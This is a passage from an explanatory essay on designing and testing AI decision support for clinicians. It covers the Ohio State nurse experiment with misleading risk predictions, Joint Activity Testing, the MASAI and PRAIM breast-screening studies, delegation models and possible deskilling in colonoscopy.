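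*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, challenges the goal itself by disputing the common assumption that an operator should know everything at all times. What people need to know depends on the conditions, the task and who is doing what. The third heuristic partly allows for this by recommending numbers, icons and pop-ups for simple, predictable situations and permanent graphs for complex, uncertain ones. But a designer can't always tell which kind of situation it is, since some cases look simple at first, as the bleeding man's did.

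### Deferring when the machine is more reliable

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone. A rule that people always make the final decision would preserve that loss in performance. Jalaeian and colleagues justify the rule mainly by arguing that users are always responsible for the outcome, even while the automation is in control. That is a reason to give people control over what they will answer for, but it doesn't show whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. A hospital or a manufacturer can also take on some of the responsibility.

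Some useful safety devices break the rule. Many hospital infusion pumps have a maximum dose for certain drugs that a nurse at the bedside cannot exceed. This protects patients from slips such as typing an extra zero. The limit is a hard stop on the scale of assertiveness, and letting the nurse dismiss it would remove much of the protection.

A fixed dose limit is easier to justify than a risk estimate, because pharmacists can check the limit in advance and it does the same thing every time. The Ohio State experiment found that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in all cases. When nobody knows in advance whether the person or the software will do better with a given patient, letting the person overrule the software is a sensible default. When a machine is reliably better at one narrow function, such as avoiding a ground collision after the pilot has passed out, designers have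 good reason to let it act first and give the person an override.

### How the set was made, and what nobody has tested

The heuristics grew out of a list of ten requirements for machines that Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) set out in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* and called "partial and preliminary". They thought forty years of research on people and machines had influenced real products too little, partly because researchers hadn't put their advice into language designers could use.

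The team developed the heuristics through a literature review and two rounds of feedback. They reviewed 120 articles on subjects including display design, human factors and cognitive psychology. Eight practitioners, with between one and 15 years of experience, then used the preliminary heuristics to evaluate five designs in realistic settings, and the team revised the wording. Thirteen other practitioners, with up to 25 years of experience, received training in the method. Each of them tried two technologies, rated both on every heuristic from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied"), and explained the ratings in writing. The team looked for common themes in the responses and revised the heuristics again.

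This process tests whether practitioners can understand and use the heuristics, so it provides only one of the five kinds of evidence, expert agreement. Jalaeian and colleagues say the set still needs an empirical evaluation, and nobody appears to have published one by October 2026.

They also don't report the ratings or how far the thirteen practitioners agreed. Agreement matters because a team will often have only one or two people to inspect a design. Agreement is often poor with older usability methods. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in 2001 and found that the average overlap between the problems two evaluators reported in the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Researchers call this disagreement the evaluator effect. *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006) examined it in tests with users.

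Evaluators are likely to disagree about the fourteenth heuristic in particular. One might give the ward display a 5 because it shows the age of the blood test, while another might give it a 2 because it omits the fluid draining from the patient's wound. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how the software will fail, but the heuristic assumes that nobody knows this in advance.

A modest first test would be to see what problems inspectors find using the heuristics. Baker (2002) did this with two earlier sets of teamwork heuristics for software that lets several people work in a shared space. People with varying expertise used them to look for problems in two such systems. One set, based on the mechanics of collaboration, worked well enough for practitioners to use. The other helped inspectors find some problems but was less promising. Both sets were based on a theory of teamwork,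 so basing a checklist on a respectable theory doesn't guarantee that it will be practical.

In August 2025, speaking about the laboratory's preliminary list, Rayo said that a technology that does well on the heuristics "probably still isn't quite ready". He also called for the two main steps of Joint Activity Testing, which are measuring people and AI together and using a range of challenging cases. For the ward display, that would mean giving nurses the bleeding man's chart among many others, in both the old and new versions of the display, and counting how many order another blood test.

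## Nurses with an AI early-warning display

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, from the Ohio State laboratory where the fourteen heuristics originated, had already run a test much like that one, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), it was one of the largest experiments of its kind. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They acted as nurses monitoring patients remotely, and each judged the same ten cases from past intensive-care records.

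For every case, the screen showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's contribution took one of four forms:

- *No AI.* Participants had only the patient's data.
- *Prediction.* A solid red bar showed the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care.
- *Annotations.* The AI marked the readings that were relevant to the patient's condition.
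- *Both.* The prediction and the annotations appeared together.

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University, or from 1 to 10, according to the researchers' article in AI Frontiers. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients with emergencies and low ratings to the others.

Compared with working without AI, participants who saw its predictions did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone moved participants' judgment in the same directions, but less.

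### What "120% worse" means

The percentages describe how well people separated the emergencies from the other patients. Imagine that nurses working without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, so the gap is 4 points. The AI then changes the gap like this:

| Effect of the AI | Gap between emergencies and other patients |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 points |
| 60% better | 6.4 points |
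| 50% worse | 2.0 points |
| 100% worse | 0 points |
| 120% worse | −0.8 points |

When the nurses perform 100% worse, their ratings contain no information about who is in danger. At 120% worse, they are slightly more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies, so a hospital that sent help in order of their concern would do worse than one that chose patients at random.

The measure tracks changes in nurses' ratings of concern, not mistakes. It treats a drop from 9 to 7 the same as a drop from 5 to 3, although a nurse would probably still call a doctor after the first and might not after the second. The rating scale also leaves more room for losses than for gains. Starting from a gap of 4 points, a nurse can gain at most 6 points but lose up to 14. This may explain some of the difference between the gains and the losses, but it can't explain why the ratings ended up reversed.

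### Why complementary strengths did not combine

The nurses and the AI looked like a good match when the researchers examined them separately, because nurses working without the AI found some cases easy that it struggled with. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety tests should check whether a person and an AI make different errors, because then each can catch some of the other's. If the software misses 10% of emergencies and the nurse misses 10% for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 1% of emergencies.

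Multiplying the two miss rates requires the nurse to judge the patient independently, which she can't do once she has read the prediction. In this example, the software misses 100 of 1,000 emergencies. A nurse who never saw its output would catch 90 of those 100. If low predictions lead her to dismiss half of those 90, she catches 45, and the number that both miss rises from 10 to 55.

Participants in the experiment who saw misleading predictions on routine cases consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the AI's output changed how people thought about the patient, and that they weren't being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. This fits what the airline pilots said aloud while they planned routes around storms. But this conclusion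 is harder to establish than the change in ratings, because a nurse who defers on purpose and a nurse who now sees the patient differently may both give a rating of 3.

If the nurse answered first, as the radiologists did, the hospital could send help whenever she was worried or the software flagged the patient. This would cause more false alarms. If the nurse and the software each wrongly flag 10% of stable patients, and their errors are independent, the hospital would respond to 19% of stable patients. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

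### Explanations as a safeguard

The annotations did little to help people notice a wrong prediction. According to Ohio State University, performance collapsed even when the explanatory data on the screen did not support the prediction. Rayo said the red bar "swept everything else away".

One likely reason is that the prediction nearly answered the question put to participants. They could quickly turn "5% likely to need emergency care" into a low rating. A mark on a rising heart rate only shows the nurse where to look, and she still has to decide what it means. The bar may also have had more influence simply because it was solid and red. The experiment can't separate these reasons, so the annotations might have had more influence if the bar had been paler.

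The laboratory had been more hopeful a year earlier. In *Early Investments for Teaming Dividends*, Morey, Gifford and Rayo (2024) described two algorithms that predicted a patient's collapse five minutes ahead. They had made the algorithms easy to interpret from the start, and reported that this "appeared to pay dividends" for the people and software together. Being able to interpret a prediction may well help, but it did not protect against bad predictions in the later experiment.

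Evidence from other teams is mixed, and much of it doesn't address wrong advice directly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. These averages cover all the scans, so they can't show whether the map helped on the ones the AI got wrong.

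*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results separately for right and wrong AI advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations still improved people's overall score for relying on the AI appropriately. The paper warns that this improvement doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. An explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often will also raise that score whenever the AI is usually right.

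*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports a more favourable result. In one study it covers, researchers gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations improved their overall performance at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. This is a counterexample to the idea that explanations do nothing, although a combined score can rise because people accept more of the good advice while rejecting no more of the bad. The review also found that over-reliance or a related bias sometimes appeared even in studies where clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's ability, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

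*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, compared four commonly studied influences on clinicians. Whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explanations and clinical expertise did.

Explanations sometimes help, but a hospital should not rely on one to expose wrong predictions until it has tested that explanation on wrong predictions. An explanation can protect against an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong and the nurse notices the difference and acts on it.

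### Which guidelines the result supports

The result supports the advice of Jalaeian and colleagues to use the least assertive design that will work. On their scale, annotations count as highlighting and a percentage prediction counts as a recommendation. The prediction influenced people more, as the command display did in the icing experiment with pilots. But the annotations also helped people less when the AI was right. The two versions also differed in content and appearance, so assertiveness may not explain all of the difference in their effects.

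The result raises a difficulty for the fourteenth heuristic, which is to show people when the system has misread the situation. This display always showed patient data that people could have checked the prediction against, but they still followed misleading predictions. A better layout might make conflicts between the data and the prediction more obvious.

The experiment left most of the other heuristics untested. Participants always made the final decision on their ratings, so the results don't show how to design an override for software that acts by itself. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that participants had other urgent work, the situation that the heuristic on modulating involvement mainly addresses. With only ten cases, they also had little time to learn how the software tended to behave.

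### How Joint Activity Testing works

Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020 as a general method, and the nurse experiment is its largest published use among those described here. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, explain that it measures how well people and machines perform together as the situation gets more challenging. Applied to an early-warning display, it goes roughly like this:

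1. Choose the people who will use the product and the job they will do with it.
2. Collect past cases whose outcome is known, and run the AI on them. Select some where it does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it misleads.
3. Pick a measure of performance that works for every case, such as how far the ratings separate emergencies from other patients.
4. Have people judge cases without the AI and with each version of the display.
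5. Plot performance against the level of challenge, with one line for each version. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, calls this a Joint Performance Graph. If a line drops sharply as the challenge rises, the design is brittle.
6. Report the results for each range of AI performance separately.

The invented figures below, which use the same 4-point gap, show why the last step matters.

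| AI's performance | Share of cases | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Misleading | 10% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Judged by the average alone, the nurses would appear to have improved by 27%, but in a tenth of cases they had become worse than chance at spotting emergencies.

Morey and Rayo say the method is meant to help testers anticipate situations they never tested. A steady decline along the graph is some reason to expect further decline beyond the tested range. But this works only if the next problem is a harder version of the ones in the test. For example, if a hospital changes the units its laboratory uses to report results, the software could fail on a patient who would have been at the easy end of the graph.

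Other experiments, such as the one with car shoppers, also include deliberate wrong answers, but the Ohio State method requires testing at several levels of AI performance and a graph that compares designs across those levels.

Other uses of the method have been smaller. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing* reports that the laboratory had applied it in four domains by October 2021. The laboratory's work has included healthcare and intelligence analysis, and most of its projects had 20 to 30 participants. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods write that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities in a product that had looked impressive by itself, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept the product, reject it or invest further. The article gives no figures for those tests. Finding problems every time is less surprising than it sounds, since the method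 requires cases on which the AI fails. It is more informative to know how far people's performance falls on those cases and whether another design reduces the fall.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review that predates the nurse experiment, called the laboratory's work promising but "not yet definitive". That still seems right, because although the studies by other teams discussed here suggest similar conclusions, none repeats the nurse experiment. The laboratory has made the code for its displays public, so another team could run the same test with the red bar replaced.

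### The three rules for evaluation

The 2025 paper proposed two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work, and the researchers added a third in AI Frontiers.

Designers should test the AI together with people, because an accuracy score for the algorithm doesn't show how its output will change people's decisions. Testers can't work this out from users' backgrounds either, since neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Morey, Rayo and Woods call joint testing the only reliable method currently available for predicting the effects in real use. They invented the method, so they have a stake in this claim, and it is too strong if it means that a laboratory test can forecast what will happen on a ward. Their results do give good support to the narrower claim that testing the algorithm alone is insufficient.

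*Use a range of challenging cases, and consider the AI's successes and failures separately.* This follows from the arithmetic above, but it is difficult in practice because testers can include only the failures they know about. For a new product with few past cases, they may have to invent some.

*Patches should not be the only safeguard.* Suppose a test reveals that the software misses slow rises in heart rate, and the company retrains it to catch them. The patch is worth having, but it leaves every failure the test missed, may introduce new ones, and doesn't help a nurse recognise the next mistake. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want evaluations to concentrate on helping people notice and recover from unexpected failures. They don't offer a tested design that achieves this, and the weak effect of the annotations suggests it will be difficult. Until somebody finds one, reducing the number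 of misleading predictions may do more good than the rule implies.

Following the rules takes far more work than scoring an algorithm by computer. At an assumed three minutes per case, 462 people judging ten cases each would spend 231 hours on the task, not counting recruitment or analysis. A large update to the software could then make the results out of date. The laboratory is developing software to prepare cases faster and a guide to simpler analyses for people with little statistical training. Small tests on early prototypes would also take less work, and could be done before the company has spent too much on the product to change it.

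### Would it happen on a real ward?

Rayo told Ohio State University that having 462 participants gave the researchers high confidence in their findings. With that many participants, the result is unlikely to depend on a few unusual ones. But the study included only ten patients, and only a few of them can have had the most misleading predictions. Adding more nurses would make the estimates for those few patients more precise, but the researchers would need more patient cases to find out how the display performs in general.

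Nearly all the participants were students. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how professionals differ. Evidence from radiology suggests that experienced people are misled less by wrong AI suggestions, but are still misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If nurses are similar, wrong suggestions would reduce experienced nurses' accuracy less than they reduced the students', but still by a lot.

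Nurses on a real ward could perform better or worse with the display than those in the experiment. A nurse on a ward can ask a colleague to look at the patient, or wait ten minutes to see whether the heart rate keeps rising. But she may also be tired, interrupted and worried about the consequences of disagreeing with the software, whereas nobody in the experiment had to explain to a manager why they had ignored the red bar. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 202 American nurses, in which only 38% felt safe overriding AI. The survey was run by a market-research company and is weak evidence about nurses as a whole.

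The biggest unknown is how often predictions mislead people in practice. At the midpoint of each range of results, a correct prediction improves judgment by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 108%. If every prediction were one or the other, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 36% were misleading. If the harm from a misleading prediction counted ten times as much, that limit would fall to about 5%.

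Because emergencies are rare, an algorithm can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of them. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients are heading for an emergency, an algorithm that misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms is 95% accurate, but it gives a misleading prediction for half of the patients who most need help.

Hospital results show that early-warning software can be worth having despite this danger. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced such a system. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports 18% lower odds of death after adjusting for the patients' risk. The software alerted rapid-response teams, which prompted somebody to examine the patient.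 A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other improvements over the same period contributed to the fall. If the software's own score decided who counted as high-risk, the figures also leave out the patients it wrongly rated as safe.

In another system, CONCERN, nurses notice possible problems and the software relays their worry to people who might otherwise have missed it. The software estimates risk from how often and when nurses check on a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) reports that patients' risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN in a study across two health systems. A low score could still do harm if it led nurses to check on a patient less often, because fewer checks would lower the score further.

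Neither result shows how staff dealt with patients whose scores were misleading. A hospital could find out by using its own records to compare how quickly staff responded to patients who deteriorated while their score was low with how quickly they responded to similar patients before the software was introduced.

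## Sharing screening work between doctors and AI

The nurses in the Ohio State experiment judged every patient themselves, whatever the software predicted. Designers can instead have software sort the cases so that people give some more attention than others. Breast screening is an obvious place to try this because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), many countries are short of radiologists, and screening finds cancer in only about five or six women in a thousand.

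### One mammogram's path through the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) appears to have been the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened to each examination:

1. A radiographer took the images, and a computer then assigned the examination at random to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which.
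2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. An examination with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. A score of 10 sent it to two, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
4. The radiologist saw the score from the start but read the images before turning on the program's marks, which highlight suspicious areas. Only examinations scoring 8 or more could have marks.
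5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. For roughly the riskiest 1%, the instruction was to recall her unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

If the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The same 16 radiologists read examinations from both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read.

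Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI half, the cancers were spread across the scores like this:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist's time therefore went to the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the detected cancers. This doesn't prove that one reader is enough for the rest, because the table would leave out any cancer that the program scored low and the radiologist then missed. Such a cancer might appear later as an *interval cancer*, one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

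### What the trial found

The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for everyone in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers.

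| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

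The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is weaker. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more of them. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data therefore fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is narrowly within the 20% limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credits AI-supported screening with a 12% reduction, but the expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

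Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of this difference comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from a drop in missed cancers. Screening and interval cancers together numbered about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had roughly the same number, so about 65 cancers found in the AI group had no counterpart in the other group within the follow-up period. All of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure, but standard reading might have found many of them at the next screening. Some might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and chance may explain a few.

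The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the lowest-grade form, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Later screening rounds should show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

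The AI's most worrying error here is giving a cancer a low score, because only one person then looks at it, and that person has already seen the score. The overall interval cancer rate mixes low-scored cancers with all the others, so a hospital that adopts the design should count its interval cancers separately for each risk score.

### Which part of the design deserves the credit

The two groups differed in several ways. In the AI group, most examinations had one reader instead of two, and the radiologists saw a risk score and marks and were instructed to recall most of the highest-risk women. Because assignment was random, the difference in detection can be attributed to these changes together, but the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

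The saving in work comes from the allocation. Only 3,800 of the 53,043 examinations scored 10 and needed a second reading, whereas every examination in the other group was read twice.

The extra cancers are harder to explain. Removing a second reader is unlikely to have helped, since Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than one did. The scores, the marks and the recall instruction are more likely causes. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to bias them, expecting high scores to reduce missed cancers and low scores to reduce false alarms. This is an unusual choice, since most of the guidelines discussed so far are meant to keep the machine's output from swaying people. If a cancer gets a low score, radiologists could be more likely to miss it.

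Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 examinations that the program flagged as riskiest. Lång and colleagues take the steady false-alarm rate as a sign that the scores and marks did not introduce a harmful bias. But that rate measures unnecessary recalls, and a bias towards clearing women would show up in missed cancers instead.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Hernström and colleagues put the gain in detection in that study and a Hungarian one at 4% to 5%. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's information while they read, or from the different software. A trial could separate the effect of allocation from that of the AI's marks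 by using four groups, with allocation alone, marks alone, both and neither.

### Germany's PRAIM study

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. The software tagged the 57% of examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists using it could see the tag before they opened the images. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist cleared one of these examinations, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

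The safety net is a critic, like the blood-bank program. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), its warning appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Finding out whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings takes two to three years of follow-up.

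The normal tag is closer to a recommendation. Radiologists who used the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but they still found 20 cancers among about 155,000 tagged examinations.

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women, but it was an observational study. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to get quickly through the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, 59% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the control group.

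Women with suspicious mammograms were therefore more common in the control group, which made the AI look less useful than it was. If the software had no effect, tagged examinations never contained cancer and the others contained 14 cancers per thousand, the AI group would have 5.7 cancers per thousand and the control group 6.5. The AI would then seem to have caused radiologists to miss cancers.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to be read with the AI, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI. In the table below, the figures for untagged examinations are calculated from the paper's counts.

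| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, all examinations | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, examinations not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 | +25% |
| Cancers found, after the full correction | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, all examinations | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, examinations not tagged normal | 91.6 | 69.9 | +31% |
| Recalls, after the full correction | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

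Radiologists found more cancers with the AI in all three comparisons, so that result looks fairly solid. The recall result depends heavily on the correction. Without it, the AI group had 16% more recalls, and comparing only the untagged examinations widens the gap. The correction presumably reverses the result because it accounts for which radiologists read the examinations, and some recall more women than others. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks, including a placebo analysis in which the apparent effect nearly vanished, as it should. But such a correction can account only for differences that researchers have identified and recorded.

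MASAI needed no such correction because a computer assigned the women to groups, so the radiologists' preferences could not affect the assignment. Its weakness is that 16 radiologists at one centre did all the reading, using images from one make of X-ray machine. PRAIM covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The two studies agree on detection, which gives somewhat more confidence in both.

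Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the gain in detection would have dropped only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The missed cancers would have included the 20 that radiologists found despite the tag.

### Why the most accurate AI may be the wrong partner

If the software handled those examinations alone, it would be what Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) call a delegate in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, an AI that acts on a case without anyone reviewing its choice. In their mathematical model, the person and the AI each have information about a case that the other lacks. The person compares the error she expects to make on that kind of case with the error she expects from the AI, then decides the case herself or hands it to the AI.

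The AI that makes the fewest mistakes alone is not necessarily the best one to delegate to. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 mammograms show a certain shadow. In 300 of them, the shadow is a scar from an earlier operation. In the other 100, it is a tumour, and none of those women has ever had an operation. The radiologist knows from the records who has had an operation, but the AI has only the image, so it has to treat all the shadows alike. It classifies the 600 mammograms without a shadow correctly.

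| | Mistakes when the AI reads all 1,000 | Mistakes when the radiologist reads the women with operations |
|---|---|---|
| AI that treats the shadow as a scar | 100 | 100 |
| AI that treats the shadow as a tumour | 300 | 0 |

The second column applies if the radiologist makes no mistakes with the women she keeps and hands over all the others to the program. A company that tested the two programs without the radiologist would choose the first, which is 90% accurate, over the second, which is 70% accurate. But the radiologist would do much better with the second, because it makes mistakes only on mammograms that she reads herself.

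Greenwood and colleagues give an example with four kinds of case. Their figures imply an average squared error of 202 for the AI that performs best alone and 268 for the best delegate when each works on its own. When each works with a person, the errors are 54.5 and 5.3, respectively. The researchers prove that the gap between the two teams' errors can be arbitrarily large.

A designer should therefore work out which cases people will hand over and build the AI for those. Retraining the AI on the cases people hand over improves it, but the process can settle on a design that isn't the best. In general, finding the best design is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large version of the problem in a reasonable time.

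The model also assumes that people know which kinds of case the AI handles better. They might learn this from experience, but the nurses who saw an early-warning display couldn't reliably tell when its predictions were right. A program specialised for the cases delegated to it is a poor substitute for the person it was designed to work with. If the radiologist is away and the hospital lets the AI read everything, the second program makes three times as many mistakes as the first.

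Neither breast-screening study tests this theory, because in both the software sorted the mammograms and radiologists read every one. But PRAIM's software is built on a similar principle. Its makers tuned the model used for the normal tag to miss very few cancers, and the model used for the safety net to raise very few false alarms.

### Whether doctors still find as much without the AI

A doctor who can overrule the software, or take over when it fails, is a good backup only if they can still do the job without it. Bainbridge's argument about practice gives a reason to doubt that they can, and a 2025 colonoscopy study seemed to confirm the doubt. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

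Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the live video. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. After adjustment for differences such as age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

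*Augmentation or erosion?* sets out objections to reading this as cause and effect, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could be responsible. For example, the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of equal length, which may have left the doctors more hurried or tired.

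After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before without it. This is also odd, because randomised trials consistently show that AI raises detection, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review. Either something else had lowered detection at these centres, such as a different mix of patients, or the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. The first explanation seems at least as likely, since only three months had passed.

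Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may still have their skills but search less carefully when the marks they are used to seeing on the screen are missing. A reminder to search carefully might fix that, whereas lost skill would need practice.

The 2026 review nevertheless treats the finding as a sign that skills may really decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since studied the question in a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial covers learning as well as loss of skill, which is sensible because a beginner might learn from the AI's marks what a flat growth looks like.

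### What this means for using the doctor as a backup

The evidence that doctors lose skill is too weak to justify withholding a system that finds more cancers, but it does give hospitals reason not to assume that their doctors perform as well without the AI as they did before it arrived. If the full decline seen in Poland is real, doctors working while the software is down would find adenomas in 60 fewer of every thousand patients than they did before AI. A guideline that names the doctor as the backup should therefore require the hospital to measure how well its doctors currently perform without AI.

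MASAI can't show how well this backup lasts. Because of random assignment, its radiologists read without AI in about half their sessions, and they would lose that practice if the hospital used AI for everyone. They might also come to rely on the program more. The gain in detection rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually encourage over-reliance.

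Allocating cases by risk also changes what radiologists see. Based on the figures from the first 80,000 women, a radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year, all with scores of 1 to 7, would find about one cancer a year. That is close to the kind of monitoring Bainbridge warned about. Mixing in examinations with higher scores would give the radiologist more practice at recognising cancer.

Hospitals could also schedule sessions without AI, but doctors would find fewer cancers in them. If AI-supported reading finds 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, as in MASAI, reading one examination in ten without it would mean finding about seven fewer cancers for every 50,000 women screened. Radiologists could instead practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, at no risk to patients. Such practice would be harder to arrange for colonoscopy, because part of the skill is handling the instrument.

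The timing of the marks may also affect doctors' unaided skill. In both breast-screening studies, radiologists searched the images before any marks appeared, so they kept practising the search. The colonoscopy software marked growths while the doctor was looking. A trial could compare doctors' unaided detection after a year of using marks that appear either during or after their own search.

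## Language-model advice for clinicians and the public

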